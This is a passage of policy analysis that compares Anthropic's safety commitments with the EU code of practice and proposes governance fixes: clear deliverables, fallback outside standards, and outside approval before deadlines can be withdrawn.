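| | Anthropic's 2023 promise | Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | EU code of practice |
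|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger that others can check | No, it depended on Anthropic's tests | Yes, fixed dates | Partly; a market launch is public, but the company judges which tier a model has reached |
| Named deliverable | Unclear, from tests alone to full safeguards | Usually clear, but never the next tier's safeguards | A measurable tier and a high-level description of its safeguards |
| Default consequence | Training stops | Anthropic reports the missed goal | The company may not proceed until it finds the risk acceptable |
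| Outside consent to changes | None; the Trust advises | None | None; the EU's AI Office receives the new version |

The ASL-3 plan of October 2024 is a good minimum for what a company should deliver by its deadline. A company could promise a document of that length for the next tier, naming the attackers or failures it covers, the planned safeguards, the evidence that would show those safeguards work, and the time needed to build them. Readers could then tell whether the company had failed to produce the document or had produced a poor one.

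The default consequence is harder to choose. Halting all training would hurt a company so much that many people never expected Anthropic to go through with it, and a threat that nobody believes does little to get a document written. A milder default might work better. If the company misses the deadline, a published outside standard could apply until the company writes its own. One candidate is the RAND security level that Anthropic now recommends to the industry for models that can help develop novel weapons. The company would then gain nothing by failing to write its own standard. This only works where an outside standard exists, as it does for protecting model weights. No equally developed standard exists for showing that a model has no dangerous goals.

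Requiring outside consent would have changed the events of March 2025 the most, but a reviewer who must approve every edit could block sensible corrections. The requirement could cover only changes that remove or postpone a deadline, leaving the company free to redraft the tiers themselves. Anthropic already has a similar procedure. Under version 3.4, the Trust must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks other developers create. Requiring the Trust's approval to withdraw a deadline as well would be a small amendment.

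The Trust is still a body that Anthropic created, and a public authority would be more independent. Anthropic itself writes that third parties overseeing all the relevant developers would probably be the best way to decide whose safety arguments are adequate. In Europe, the AI Office comes closest to this. Companies that sign the chapter must give it their unredacted frameworks within five business days of confirming them, and must record how and why they changed them. In a separate statement, the experts who led the drafting warned the European Commission that the office needed many more staff, with its AI safety unit growing to 100 people, and that watching developments at the frontier was "nobody's job" there. An authority in that position could notice that a company had deleted a deadline, but would struggle to judge whether the event that triggers the deadline had already happened.
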